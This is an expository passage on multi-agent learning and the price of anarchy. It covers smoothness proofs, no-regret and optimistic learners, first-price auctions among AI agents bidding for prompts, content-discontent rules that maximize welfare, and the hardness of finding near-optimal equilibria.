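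Each term on the left is the loss of one agent that switches to its part of s* while everyone else stays at s. The agents switch separately, so the sum does not describe a situation that occurs. In the four-driver Braess network, let s be the equilibrium in which everybody uses the shortcut and s* the optimum. A driver who goes back to an old route alone needs 85 minutes, so the left side is 4 × 85 = 340 minutes. This is more than the optimum's total of 260 minutes because the lone driver still shares a narrow road with the other three. Smoothness limits how much the other agents' current choices can add to the losses from switching to s*.

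Now let s be a Nash equilibrium and s* a social optimum, with λ > 0 and μ < 1. Then

C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s)
≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)
≤ λ C(s*) + μ C(s).

The second line holds because no agent at an equilibrium gains by switching, and the third is smoothness. Moving μC(s) to the left and dividing by 1 − μ gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*),

so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to compare each agent's loss with what it would lose by playing its part of the optimum. That part is the same strategy in every round, and regret compares an agent with every fixed strategy. So the proof also works for learners. Suppose the agents make the joint choices s¹, …, sᵀ over T rounds, and agent i ends up with regret Rᵢ. By the definition of regret,

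Σₜ Cᵢ(sᵗ) ≤ Σₜ Cᵢ(s*ᵢ, sᵗ₋ᵢ) + Rᵢ.

Add this up over all agents and apply smoothness in each round:

Σₜ C(sᵗ) ≤ λT C(s*) + μ Σₜ C(sᵗ) + Σᵢ Rᵢ.

Rearranging as before and dividing by T gives

average total loss ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(s*) + 1/(1 − μ) · (Σᵢ Rᵢ)/T.

The first term is the equilibrium bound. The second is the additional loss while agents are still learning, which tends to zero for no-regret learners. With μ = 1/3, for example, the total travel time of four drivers who each have a regret of 2 minutes per trip can exceed the equilibrium bound by at most 1.5 × 8 = 12 minutes. The argument holds for any learning rule, even if different agents use different ones.

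The smoothness inequality is reversed when agents receive rewards. A game is smooth if the rewards agents would get by each switching alone from s to their part of s* add up to at least λW(s*) − μW(s), and welfare is then at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum. Vetta's valid utility games satisfy this with λ = μ = 1 when adding elements never lowers welfare. The first three lines of the proof in the previous section hold for any joint choice, and only the fourth requires an equilibrium. Vetta's guarantee of half the optimum therefore extends to no-regret learners, as Blum and colleagues had already shown directly.

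They also proved that if any number of other agents join, however they behave, welfare is still at least half of what the learners could have achieved on their own.

The no-regret assumption matters. Blum and colleagues point to a valid utility game in which agents take turns switching to the action that is best at that moment. Each agent's average reward tends to zero as the number of agents grows, although each could have secured a reward of 1 in every round.

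Some bounds on equilibria do not carry over to learners. One is the 4/3 bound for selfish agents that don't randomize and each pick a single resource with affine delay from a common list. The coin-toss equilibrium of the two-link game has a ratio of 3/2, so no smoothness proof can give 4/3. In games where agents build a network together, the left side of the smoothness inequality can be infinite, because combining one agent's optimal links with the others' present links may leave the network disconnected.

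### Whole drivers and tiny drivers

Affine congestion games show how one finds λ and μ in practice. Recall that each road has a delay of an + b when n agents use it. The derivation rests on an inequality for non-negative integers y and z:

y(z + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)z².

The inequality is obvious for y = 0. For y = 1 it becomes (z − 1)(z − 2) ≥ 0, which holds for every integer z because no integer lies strictly between 1 and 2. For y ≥ 2, adding yz ≤ (3/4)y² + (1/3)z² and y ≤ y²/2 gives a stronger bound than needed.

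Let z be the number of agents on a road under s, and y the number under s*. Exactly y agents consider switching to a strategy that includes this road, and each of them would find at most z + 1 agents there, counting itself. The road therefore adds at most (a(z + 1) + b)y to the left side of the smoothness condition. By the inequality,

ay(z + 1) + by ≤ (5/3)(ay + b)y + (1/3)(az + b)z.

The terms (ay + b)y and (az + b)z are the road's contributions to C(s*) and C(s). Summing over all roads shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

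Three drivers are enough to reach this bound. Each has a short route made up of a front road and a back road, and every road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Each driver can also take a detour over the front roads of both other drivers and the back road of the next driver in the circle. If all three use their short routes, each needs 2 minutes, for a total of 6. If all three take their detours, every front road carries two drivers and every back road one, so each driver needs 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 minutes, for a total of 15. If one driver then switched to the short route, they would be the third on its front road and the second on its back road, which also takes 5 minutes. So nobody gains by switching, and the ratio of the totals is 15/6 = 5/2. When all three take their detours, each road carries one or two drivers, the two values of z at which the inequality becomes an equality for y = 1.

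Roughgarden proved that for any set of allowed delay functions, smoothness gives the exact worst-case price of anarchy of the resulting congestion games. So in the worst case, learners do no worse in these games than agents at an equilibrium.

The guarantees also cover agents that learn imperfectly. If each agent's average loss is within a factor of 1 + ε of the best fixed strategy, the bound for affine delays becomes (5 + 5ε)/(2 − ε), or about 2.9 when ε = 0.1. In the long run, the total loss of no-regret learners is also no higher than the lowest total loss that perfectly coordinated agents could achieve with two copies of every agent on the same roads.

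Much of the damage comes from the "+1" in the inequality, which is the delay a driver adds to a road by joining it. If traffic consists of infinitely many tiny drivers, a single driver adds nothing, and y and z can be any non-negative amounts. It is then enough that

yz ≤ y² + (1/4)z²,

which holds because (y − z/2)² is never negative. *Learning in Games* (2016) lists the resulting constants, λ = 1 and μ = 1/4, which give a price of anarchy of at most 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos (2001), in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*, had proved this bound before anyone had defined smoothness.

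Two roads are enough to reach the 4/3 bound on the price of anarchy for linear delays. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses it. The second road is never slower, so all the traffic ends up there and everyone needs an hour. Splitting the traffic evenly would reduce the average to 3/4 of an hour. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) proved a stronger result about learning for the case where each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. They showed that the traffic of no-regret learners comes close to an equilibrium, at a speed that depends on their regret and on how steeply delays rise with traffic.

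### How quickly the guarantee takes hold

The error term depends on the sum of the agents' regrets. With ordinary learning rules, each regret can grow like √T, so the average loss approaches the guarantee at a rate of 1/√T. No learner can improve on this rate against an arbitrary opponent. But agents in a game mostly face other learners, which change their strategies gradually, so they are fairly predictable.

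Syrgkanis, Luo and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Convergence of Regularized Learning in Games*, took advantage of this with *optimistic* learners. An ordinary learner of the type they study chooses the mix of strategies that would have done best so far, with a penalty that keeps the mix from changing too abruptly. An optimistic learner does the same but counts the latest round twice, as a forecast of the next one. Its regret then satisfies

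regret ≤ α + β · (changes in the rewards it faces) − γ · (changes in its own mix),

where α, β and γ are positive constants and each bracket is a sum of squared changes from round to round.

The rewards an agent faces change only because the other agents change their mixes. When we add the inequality up over all n agents, each agent's changes of mix therefore appear with a plus sign in the bounds on the other agents' regrets and with a minus sign in the bound on its own. If β ≤ γ/(n − 1)², which a small enough learning rate ensures, the minus terms are at least as large as the plus terms. The regrets then sum to at most nα, however long the agents play, so the average loss approaches the guarantee at a rate of 1/T.

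When n agents have d strategies each and rewards lie between 0 and 1, one version of the method keeps the sum of the agents' regrets below 2n(n − 1) ln d, which is about 55 for four agents with ten strategies each. The table compares this bound with a standard one for ordinary learners, √(½T ln d) per agent over T rounds.

| Rounds | Summed regret per round, ordinary learners | Summed regret per round, optimistic learners |
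|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.055 |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 0.00055 |

These are upper bounds, and for about the first 165 rounds the bound for ordinary learners is lower. The optimistic bound also grows with the square of the number of agents. It requires every agent to use a suitable rule and to find out after each round what each of its strategies would have earned, and most agents in practice don't get that much information.

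The sum of regrets can be small even if one agent's regret is large, because other agents may have done better than any fixed strategy. Syrgkanis and colleagues bounded each agent's regret by about T^(1/4), but only with a different learning rate from the one that bounds the sum. Later papers reduced the individual bound to the order of log T for particular algorithms. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Cautious Optimism*, achieved the same order for a broad family of algorithms by adjusting each agent's learning rate during play, while also keeping the sum of regrets bounded. Against arbitrary opponents, each agent's regret still grows no faster than about √T.

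### When the guarantee reaches the optimum

Faster learning brings the agents to the guarantee sooner, but the guarantee depends on the game. In some games it comes arbitrarily close to the optimum. One example is the two-link game with an even number k of agents, as k grows. An agent that picks a link by tossing a coin meets half of the other k − 1 agents on average, whatever they do, so its average loss is (k + 1)/2. The better of the two fixed links is at least as good as the coin, so a no-regret learner does at least this well in the long run. If all the agents are no-regret learners, their total loss is then at most k(k + 1)/2 per round, compared with k²/2 at the optimum, so the ratio is at most 1 + 1/k. This bound is 3/2 for two agents and 1.01 for 100.

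*On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) studies this situation in general. Its condition, stated in terms of rewards, is that λ/(1 + μ) tends to 1 as the number of agents grows, while λ and μ stay bounded. The welfare of no-regret learners then tends to the optimum. Economists have found this in many large markets, where each participant has a negligible influence on the outcome.

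Anagnostides and Sandholm's new result is that if λ/(1 + μ) tends to 1 fast enough, optimistic learners come close to a Nash equilibrium in a slightly weakened sense, in which all but a vanishing share of the agents are playing almost as well as they can. This is surprising because finding even this weakened equilibrium is computationally hard in general.

In the regret inequality for optimistic learners, a slightly smaller learning rate makes the negative terms outweigh the positive ones, so agents that keep changing their mixes push the sum of their regrets further and further below zero. A negative sum means that average welfare is higher than the smoothness guarantee. If the guarantee equals the optimum, welfare cannot exceed it, so the agents must almost stop changing their mixes, and optimistic learners that have stopped are close to an equilibrium. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond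 Zero-Sum Games* (2022) states that in smooth games generally, either the agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium at some point, or their average welfare exceeds the smoothness guarantee.

Two-player zero-sum games also meet the condition once a constant is added to the payoffs to make their total positive. This is less impressive, because every outcome of such a game has the same total payoff and is therefore optimal.

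### AI agents that bid for work

An application from October 2026 concerns markets in which AI agents compete to answer a user's prompt. Each agent has a value for the prompt, equal to the reward it expects for its answer minus the cost of producing it. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Agents therefore bid less than their value, and the wrong one can win. If an agent with a value of 10 bids 6, an agent with a value of 7 can win with a bid of 6.5, and welfare is 7 instead of 10. (Welfare here includes the payment to the platform, so it equals the winner's value.)

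A smoothness-style argument limits this loss. Any agent could bid half its value v. It would then either win and keep v/2, or lose because somebody else is already bidding at least v/2. Either way, its profit plus the current winning bid is at least v/2. At equilibrium, the agent with the highest value earns at least as much as it would from bidding this way, so the profits and the payment together come to at least half of the highest value. Choosing the alternative bids more carefully raises the bound from one half to 1 − 1/e, about 63%, which corresponds to a price of anarchy of 1.58.

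This bound holds even if the agents' values are correlated, which is unusual. *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* (Roughgarden, 2014) showed that smoothness bounds extend to agents with private information if their preferences are independent, but that no general extension exists if they are correlated. For first-price auctions, the price of anarchy falls further, to about 1.16, if the agents' values are independent.

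Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, argue that markets for AI agents are rarely as bad as the worst case, because several models are often nearly as good as the best one. Suppose at least two agents always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the expected highest value. Competition between them pushes the winning bid up to this floor, and the equilibrium also recovers 63% of whatever value lies above it. Altogether welfare is at least

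(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the optimum. For α = 1/2 the price of anarchy is at most about 1.22.

If the floor sometimes fails, the number of competitors becomes important. Trivedi and colleagues consider a market in which some agents reach 90% of the expected highest value on at least 90% of prompts. With two such agents the bound stays at 1.58, but it falls to about 1.35 with four and 1.19 with sixteen. A platform can also create a floor by entering a model of its own that always bids its true value.

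They tested this on EmbedLLM, a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts with scored answers, using 110 language models as bidders. The price of anarchy was 1.008 at a typical equilibrium and 1.012 at one they had steered towards low welfare. Sending each type of prompt to the model that is best at that type on average gave 1.12, because a specialist would do better on some of those prompts. The theoretical bound for the same market was 1.25. The market did worst when there was little competition. In a group of one strong general model and three weak specialists, bidding lost 5.1% of the possible welfare, and replacing one of the specialists with a second strong model cut the loss to 0.8%.

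The new bounds apply to Bayes–Nash equilibria, in which every agent bids as well as it can given how values are distributed and how the others bid. They do not cover agents that are still learning to bid. The simpler argument covers them because a learner can measure its regret against the fixed rule "bid half your value", but it only gives a ratio of 2.

### Games with a changing state

The results so far assume that agents play the same game afresh each round. Reinforcement learners usually face a *Markov game*, in which their actions also change a state, such as the positions of several robots, and the state affects later rewards. An agent's strategy is then a policy, which specifies how to act in each state. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, extended smoothness to this setting by replacing each agent's reward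 with its value, the expected discounted sum of its future rewards. They showed that a Markov game is smooth if its rewards and state transitions are smooth in a suitable sense.

The equilibrium proof then works as before. If no agent can raise its value by more than ε by changing its policy alone, the n agents' total value is at least

(λ · optimum − nε)/(1 + μ).

Chen, Zhang and Doan also give a guarantee for policy-gradient learners in Markov potential games, where a single function tracks every agent's gains. In each round, every agent works out an improved policy while the others' policies stay fixed, but only the agent with the largest gain keeps its new policy. Chen, Zhang and Doan describe their bound as the first of its kind for these games.

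This procedure is not fully independent learning, because somebody has to compare the agents' gains and pick a winner in every round. The paper uses it because its analysis could not relate progress in the potential to distance from equilibrium when all agents update at once. For ordinary policy gradients with simultaneous updates, the paper proves that the agents reach a Nash equilibrium if their parameters converge, but it gives no convergence rate.

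### Learners that stay at the bound

None of these guarantees ensures that agents move towards the optimum. In the three-driver example with a ratio of 5/2, adding a private stretch of a hundredth of a minute to each short route makes the detours strictly better as long as everyone else takes them, and the ratio is still about 2.49. Drivers who start on the detours have no regret and no reason to explore, so a faster learning rule changes nothing. They could cut their travel time from 5 minutes to about 2 only if they all switched together.

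In other games the bound is too weak to be useful. In the game of effort, for example, the price of anarchy grows without limit as κ shrinks, so any valid smoothness bound must too.

The guarantee also covers only average welfare over many rounds. Welfare in a single round can be much lower, and the guarantee does not establish whether play ever becomes stable.

Xu and Zhao (2020) explain in *Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that in smooth games, no-regret learners that don't know the game have the same welfare guarantee as fully informed agents at equilibrium. They add that to achieve higher welfare than that, the agents have to cooperate, for example by all following a learning rule designed for the good of the group.

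## Learning rules that aim at maximal welfare, from 2011

Agents often lack the information about the group that a rule designed for the group's good would seem to need. In a wind farm, for example, each turbine slows the wind for the ones behind it, so the farm may produce more power if the front turbines produce less than they could. To reward each turbine with its marginal contribution, engineers would have to calculate what the farm would produce without it, but they understand the airflow too poorly to do that. A turbine can observe only its own setting and output. Game theorists call a learning rule that uses nothing else *completely uncoupled*.

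Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, found a completely uncoupled rule that leads to the social optimum, even when that optimum is not an equilibrium. The journal version is Marden, Pao and Young (2014).

### Content and discontent agents

Payoffs in this work are rewards between 0 and 1. Each agent stores a benchmark action, a benchmark payoff and a "mood", which is either content or discontent. A small number ε controls how rare experiments are, and c is a constant at least as large as the number of agents n. Each round goes as follows:

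1. A content agent repeats its benchmark action, but with probability ε^c it tries a different one.
2. A discontent agent picks any of its actions at random.
3. A content agent whose action and payoff both match its benchmark changes nothing.
4. Every other agent adopts its latest action and payoff u as its new benchmark. It becomes content with probability ε^(1−u), and otherwise discontent.

The rule is a relative of win-stay, lose-shift, in which an agent repeats whatever paid well. To see why it favours high welfare, suppose that all the agents are discontent and happen to make the joint choice a. The probability that they all become content at once is

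ε^(1−u₁) · ε^(1−u₂) · … · ε^(1−uₙ) = ε^(n−W(a)).

Multiplying the agents' probabilities adds up their payoffs in the exponent, so the chance of settling at a joint choice a depends on its welfare W(a), which no agent sees. A single experiment is enough to make the agents leave, and experiments are equally rare at every joint choice. The agents therefore stay about equally long at each joint choice but settle more often at those with higher welfare. If one joint choice has d more welfare than another, the agents spend about ε^(−d) times as many rounds there, and this factor grows without limit as ε shrinks. Marden and colleagues proved that, in the limit, the agents spend almost all their time at welfare-maximizing choices.

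The prisoner's dilemma is a good test because selfish agents do badly in it. Each of two agents cooperates or defects, and defecting pays more whatever the other does. The payoffs below come from *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026). The last two columns use ε = 0.01 and c = 2.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Welfare | Chance that two discontent agents both accept it | Share of all rounds |
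|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.0 | 1% | 50% |
| Only one defects | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.4% | 41% |
| Both defect | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.06% | 7% |

Suppose both agents start out content and defecting, which is the game's only equilibrium. On average, one of them experiments after about 5,000 rounds. If agent 1 cooperates, it gets 0 and almost certainly becomes discontent. Agent 2's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.8, but because this no longer matches its benchmark, agent 2 has a 60% chance of becoming discontent too. Suppose it stays content, with 0.8 as its new benchmark. In the next round, agent 1 chooses at random and defects. Agent 2's payoff falls back to 0.2, and it becomes discontent with a probability of 97%. Once both agents are discontent, they choose at random and take about 120 rounds on average to settle on a pair of actions, most often mutual cooperation.

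These agents use only local information, but unlike selfish agents, they do not pursue their own payoffs. Each could get 0.8 instead of 0.5 by defecting against a cooperating partner, so an agent that keeps cooperating has a regret of 0.3 per round. No-regret learners would end up defecting nearly all the time, with a price of anarchy of 1.0/0.4 = 2.5.

The rule is also slow in this example. To raise the share of mutual cooperation from 50% to about 90%, ε must fall to about 5 in 10 million, and each agent then experiments about once in four trillion rounds.

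The theorem requires the game to be *interdependent*. For every joint choice and every way of splitting the agents into two groups, each group must be able to change the payoff of somebody in the other by changing its own actions. This lets discontent spread until everyone is searching again. The game of effort meets this condition if the agents choose from a finite list of effort levels and their losses are converted to rewards. With this learning rule, they would spend nearly all their time at the best levels on the list, whereas gradient descent leads to the worst outcome.

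Two turbines in line with a steady wind do not meet the condition. The front one takes wind from the rear one, but the rear one has almost no effect on the front one, so the front one learns to maximize its own output. Menon and Baras dealt with this problem in 2013 by letting agents also send each other their moods, according to *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-Bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025). Real turbines also face gusts, and the original rule treats any change in payoff as a reason to reconsider. In a variant from *Distributed Learning in the Presence of Disturbances* (2016), content agents ignore changes below a fixed size.

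### One bit from each agent

Kiremitci and colleagues tried the original rule on a random game with ten agents and two actions each, which has 1,024 joint choices. Even with the best value of ε they found, the agents played the welfare-maximizing joint choice in a negligible share of 10 billion rounds, and average welfare was about 11% below the maximum.

Their own method replaces moods with a signal. During an exploration phase, every agent acts at random. After each round, it broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1−u), where u is its latest payoff, and otherwise a 0. All n agents send a 1 with probability ε^(n−W(a)), just as in the earlier calculation. When this happens, each agent adds a point to the action it has just played. At the end of the phase, each agent commits to its action with the most points. The game doesn't have to be interdependent, because every agent can influence all the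 others through its signal.

Kiremitci and colleagues measure regret as the total welfare lost over T rounds compared with the social optimum. They prove that expected regret grows no faster than log T if the exploration phase has the right length. The proof's two main assumptions are that only one joint choice is optimal and that ε is small enough for the unanimous signals at the optimum to outnumber those at all other joint choices combined.

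The first assumption rules out the two-link game, which has two optimal choices. Each agent gives points only to its own actions, so both links get about the same number of points, and both agents may commit to link 1. The assumption is unnecessary if agents can observe the whole joint choice. The content and discontent rule works without it.

The second assumption makes the exploration phase long. In the prisoner's dilemma, ε must be below about 0.001, and the proof then needs about 100 billion rounds of exploration. In practice, a few hundred thousand rounds would nearly always be enough at ε = 0.0004, because unanimous signals for mutual cooperation arrive about once in 10,000 rounds, nearly five times as often as for either outcome with a single defector. But the constant in the regret bound also grows with the number of joint choices, which doubles with each added agent that has two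 actions.

In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, Kiremitci and Sayin (2026) drop the requirement that every agent hear every other agent in every round. Their agents talk only to their current neighbours and pass on tables of recent, time-stamped signals, so a signal can travel through the network even if a link fails. By default, the agents look for the equilibrium with the highest welfare. They work in phases, in which each agent mostly plays one action but sometimes tries others to check that it could not do much better. If the agents tolerate a loss of any size from not playing their best reply, the goal becomes plain welfare maximization.

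The proof assumes that each link is active at random in each phase, independently of the others, that the best target is unique, and that phases are long enough to make errors in estimating payoffs negligible. Expected regret is then on the order of εT + log T, where ε now stands for the probability of trying other actions within a phase. The first term is proportional to T, so the average regret per round need not tend to zero. This term arises because agents judge their actions while the others are still experimenting.

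Longer tables shorten the search. With seven agents and each link active 20% of the time, the probability that a given signal reaches everyone is at least 9% with tables covering five phases and 51% with tables covering ten. The exploration length in the proof depends on the inverse square of this figure, so going from five phases to ten cuts it by a factor of about 30. Kiremitci and Sayin simulated seven agents with three actions each, in a game whose social optimum was not an equilibrium. Over a million phases, average welfare came close to the target, whether the agents sought the optimum or the best equilibrium. Shorter tables made learning slower and more variable.

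### One agent that breaks the rule

All these guarantees assume that everyone follows the rule. Shah and Marden studied what happens to content and discontent agents when one agent doesn't. If that agent acts at random forever, as a faulty turbine might, the others never settle, because their payoffs keep changing. An agent stuck on a single action can also lower welfare. If agent 1 in the prisoner's dilemma always cooperates, agent 2 is in effect learning alone and settles on defecting. Welfare is then 0.8 instead of 1, although agent 1 is playing its part of the optimum.

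No completely uncoupled rule can maximize welfare in every game when an agent is stuck. In one of Shah and Marden's examples, agent 3 is stuck on an action that leaves agent 1 with a payoff of 0 from its first action and 0.1 from its second, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 1's first action is best for the group if it lets agent 2 earn 0.9, but its second is best if that 0.9 is changed to 0. Agent 1 observes the same payoffs in both games, so it cannot learn to choose correctly in both.

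A selfish agent can exploit the rule. Suppose an agent becomes content with probability ε^(b(1−u)), where a larger b makes it harder to satisfy. If agent 1 uses b = 1 and agent 2 uses b = ½, the pair maximizes welfare with agent 1's payoff counted twice. Mutual cooperation then scores 1.5, but agent 1 defecting while agent 2 cooperates scores 1.6, so the agents settle on agent 1's defection. If agent 2 also uses b = 1, agent 1 can't choose a larger b under the rule, but it can switch to a different rule. It can then keep rejecting every outcome except its own best, which unsettles agent 2 and restarts the search.

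Shah and Marden proved that every completely uncoupled rule that maximizes welfare is open to this kind of exploitation in some game. Suppose agent 1 follows the rule but feeds it false payoffs, with 0.01 in place of 0.2, 0.02 in place of 0.5 and 0.9 in place of 0.8. Agent 2 sees only its own payoffs, so learning proceeds as if the false payoffs were real. By assumption, the rule then selects the outcome with the highest total payoff under the false numbers. Of the four outcomes, that is agent 1 defecting alone, with a total of 0.9, compared with 0.52 for mutual cooperation. Agent 1's real payoff is therefore 0.8 instead of 0.5.

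Shah and Marden suggest that communication might make learning more robust by letting agents detect a deviant. One-bit signals are not enough for this, because an agent that bases its signals on false payoffs shifts the points in the same way.

### The best equilibrium is hard to find

No-regret learners are harder to exploit because they keep their regret low whatever the others do. The constant-factor guarantee also applies to them in smooth games. But a game can have many coarse correlated equilibria, and the guarantee does not settle whether learners could quickly reach the best one. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* (Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm, 2024) proved a limit for games with two agents and n actions each.

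In any one round, the two agents randomize independently, which gives a *product distribution* over joint choices. A record of T rounds is therefore a mixture of T product distributions, which Anagnostides and colleagues call *T-sparse*. A 1-sparse coarse correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. In the two-link game, the signal that swaps the agents between links gives a 2-sparse equilibrium. With T = n, a mixture can represent any distribution by using one component for each of agent 1's n actions.

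At T = n, linear programming finds the coarse correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n). For T = n^(1−ε), for any fixed ε > 0, Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, even if the equilibrium condition and the welfare may both be off by a small amount that shrinks as a power of n. A polynomial-time method for this problem would imply that P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

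Unless P = NP, learners that compute each round in polynomial time cannot always reach a near-optimal equilibrium in n^(1−ε) rounds, even if they know the whole game and coordinate every step. This is fewer than the n rounds needed to try every action once, and the theorem does not rule out success in more rounds.

The proof turns the search for a large *clique*, a group of people who are all friends, into a game. Each agent names one of n people. If the two people named are friends, or the same person, each agent earns ½, plus a tiny bonus if they are the same person. An agent can instead guess whom the other will name, and wins k/2 from the other agent if the guess is correct. Guessing is worthwhile if the other agent names any one person with a probability above about 1/k, so both agents must spread their choices over at least k people. For welfare to be near its maximum, the people they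 name must nearly always be friends, and the bonus gives both agents a reason to name the same people. A Nash equilibrium with high welfare therefore reveals a clique of size k.

Gilboa and Zemel used a construction of this kind for Nash equilibria in 1989. With more rounds, the agents can also split a clique of twelve into three groups of four and name people from only one group in each round. Over all rounds, each person comes up only one time in twelve, so a guess fixed in advance doesn't help, but each round reveals a clique of only four. In general, a T-sparse equilibrium reveals a clique at least 1/(2T) the size of the largest. The limit on T follows from Zuckerman's 2007 proof that finding a clique within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest is NP-hard.

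A separate result covers learners that accept larger errors. Finding Nash equilibria with errors of that size takes at most about n^(log n) steps, which is more than polynomial but few enough that a proof of NP-hardness is unlikely. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore rely on the *planted clique conjecture*. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among n people are friends, and somebody then secretly makes everyone in a small group friends with each other. The conjecture is that finding a group whose size is a power of log n takes about n^(log n) steps. If the conjecture is true, finding near-optimal equilibria also takes about that many steps when the number of rounds and the error are constant. The same holds if the number of rounds grows as a power of log n and the error shrinks in a similar way.

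Neither assumption had been settled by early December 2026. Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that P versus NP is still open and that he expects no proof in his lifetime. In September, *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) stated that no polynomial-time method is known for planted cliques much smaller than √n. In November, *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) built an encryption scheme on a version of the conjecture.

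In October 2026, OpenAI disproved a related assumption, the exponential-time hypothesis, which had implied strong lower bounds on the time needed to find cliques. The new algorithm is still much slower than polynomial (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026), so it does not affect the NP-hardness result.

### Why both kinds of result can be true

In the social optimum of the clique game, both agents name the same person, for a total payoff slightly above 1. This outcome is easy to find by searching the payoff table for the entry with the largest total, and content and discontent agents would find it too. But it is not an equilibrium, because each agent could win k/2 by guessing. The computational difficulty comes from requiring high welfare and low regret together.

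| | Content and discontent agents | One-bit signals | Near-optimal no-regret play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents must | Follow the rule even if deviating pays | Follow the rule and signal honestly | Have almost no regret |
| Outcome | Maximal welfare | Maximal welfare | Nearly the best T-sparse equilibrium |
| Time | No bound, only a limit as ε shrinks | Regret of order log T, with a very large constant | Not polynomial for T = n^(1−ε), unless P = NP |

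In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so agents that reach the social optimum must have regret.

Kiremitci and Sayin's agents look for the best equilibrium only among those in which nobody randomizes. Each of these is a single entry in the payoff table, so an n-by-n table has only n² entries to check. In the clique game, the best such equilibrium has both agents guessing, for a total payoff of 0, while the equilibria that are hard to find have a total payoff of about 1.

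With many agents, the size of the payoff table becomes the obstacle. A hundred agents with two actions each have about 10³⁰ joint choices, and neither the content and discontent rule nor the one-bit method is guaranteed to find the best one without a search on that scale.

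## A local price of anarchy that agents can estimate, 2020 to 2022

Gemp and colleagues introduced a *local price of anarchy* in work that first appeared in 2020 and was published in 2022. It applies the usual ratio to a small game containing only the agents' current strategies, their next ones and the points in between. Agents can estimate it while they learn, using little more than the changes in their own losses from one step to the next, even when there are 10³⁰ joint choices and they cannot search them all. When the estimate rises, they can change their incentives.

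### Why agents cannot use the ordinary ratio

To calculate the ordinary price of anarchy, an agent needs the total loss at the social optimum and at the worst equilibrium. The worst equilibrium is hard to find even in a game with two agents.

*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows how to turn any logical formula into a two-agent game. Both agents quitting is always an equilibrium, and it gives each a reward of 0. Any other equilibrium gives each agent a reward of 1, and one exists only if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. Checking whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard, so determining the welfare of the best equilibrium is also NP-hard.

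Subtracting 3 from each agent's payoff whenever the *other* agent doesn't quit extends the argument to the worst equilibrium. Neither agent can influence its own deduction, so the equilibria stay the same. But the equilibria that depend on the formula now give each agent −2, which makes them the worst ones.

Knowing the ratio would not make equilibria easy to find either. Anagnostides and Sandholm point out that with three or more agents, computing even an approximate Nash equilibrium remains intractable when the price of anarchy is guaranteed to be 1, assuming that a class of search problems called PPAD has no polynomial-time solution. Adding a passive third agent to a hard two-agent game, with a payoff that brings the total to a fixed amount, makes every outcome optimal but leaves the original agents' problem as hard as before. Barman and Ligett (2015) proved a related result for a looser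 notion of equilibrium in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*. In games with many agents and a compact description, it is NP-hard to find any coarse correlated equilibrium with higher welfare than the worst one.

A designer can avoid these problems by working out the worst case for a whole class of games in advance, as *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) does, but learning agents may not know which class their game belongs to. Many worst-case bounds also rely on smoothness, a property that can fail even in games where selfish play does no harm. In one example from Gemp and colleagues, two agents choose numbers x and y, and each has the loss (x + y)². Every equilibrium is optimal, but no constants λ and μ satisfy the smoothness condition.

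Even if agents knew the ratio, it would be poor feedback. Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues note in *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* that the price of anarchy does not depend on the learning process. In the game of effort with κ = 0.1, it is about 5.3 whether the agents are working hard or not at all, so they cannot use it to judge whether their latest step helped.

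### One step as a small game

Let x be the agents' present joint strategy, and let F(x) list their gradients, each one the slope of an agent's loss in its own strategy. If all agents take a gradient step of size Δt at once, they arrive at

x′ = x − Δt · F(x).

Gemp and colleagues restrict the game to the segment from x to x′ and define

local price of anarchy = (total loss at the worst equilibrium of the restricted game) / (lowest total loss on the segment).

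The restricted game needs some interpretation, because an agent that moves alone would leave the segment. In Gemp and colleagues' worked example, each agent in effect chooses how far to move along its own part of the step. The denominator covers only points where all agents have moved the same fraction of the way.

Their example has two agents with losses of the form

f₁ = x₁ − 2x₂  and  f₂ = x₂ − 2x₁.

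An agent that lowers its own number by 1 reduces its own loss by 1 and raises the other agent's loss by 2. Suppose both agents start at x₁ = x₂ = −1, where each loss is 1, and use a step size of 0.1. The slope of each agent's loss in its own number is 1, so both numbers fall to −1.1, and each loss rises to −1.1 + 2.2 = 1.1.

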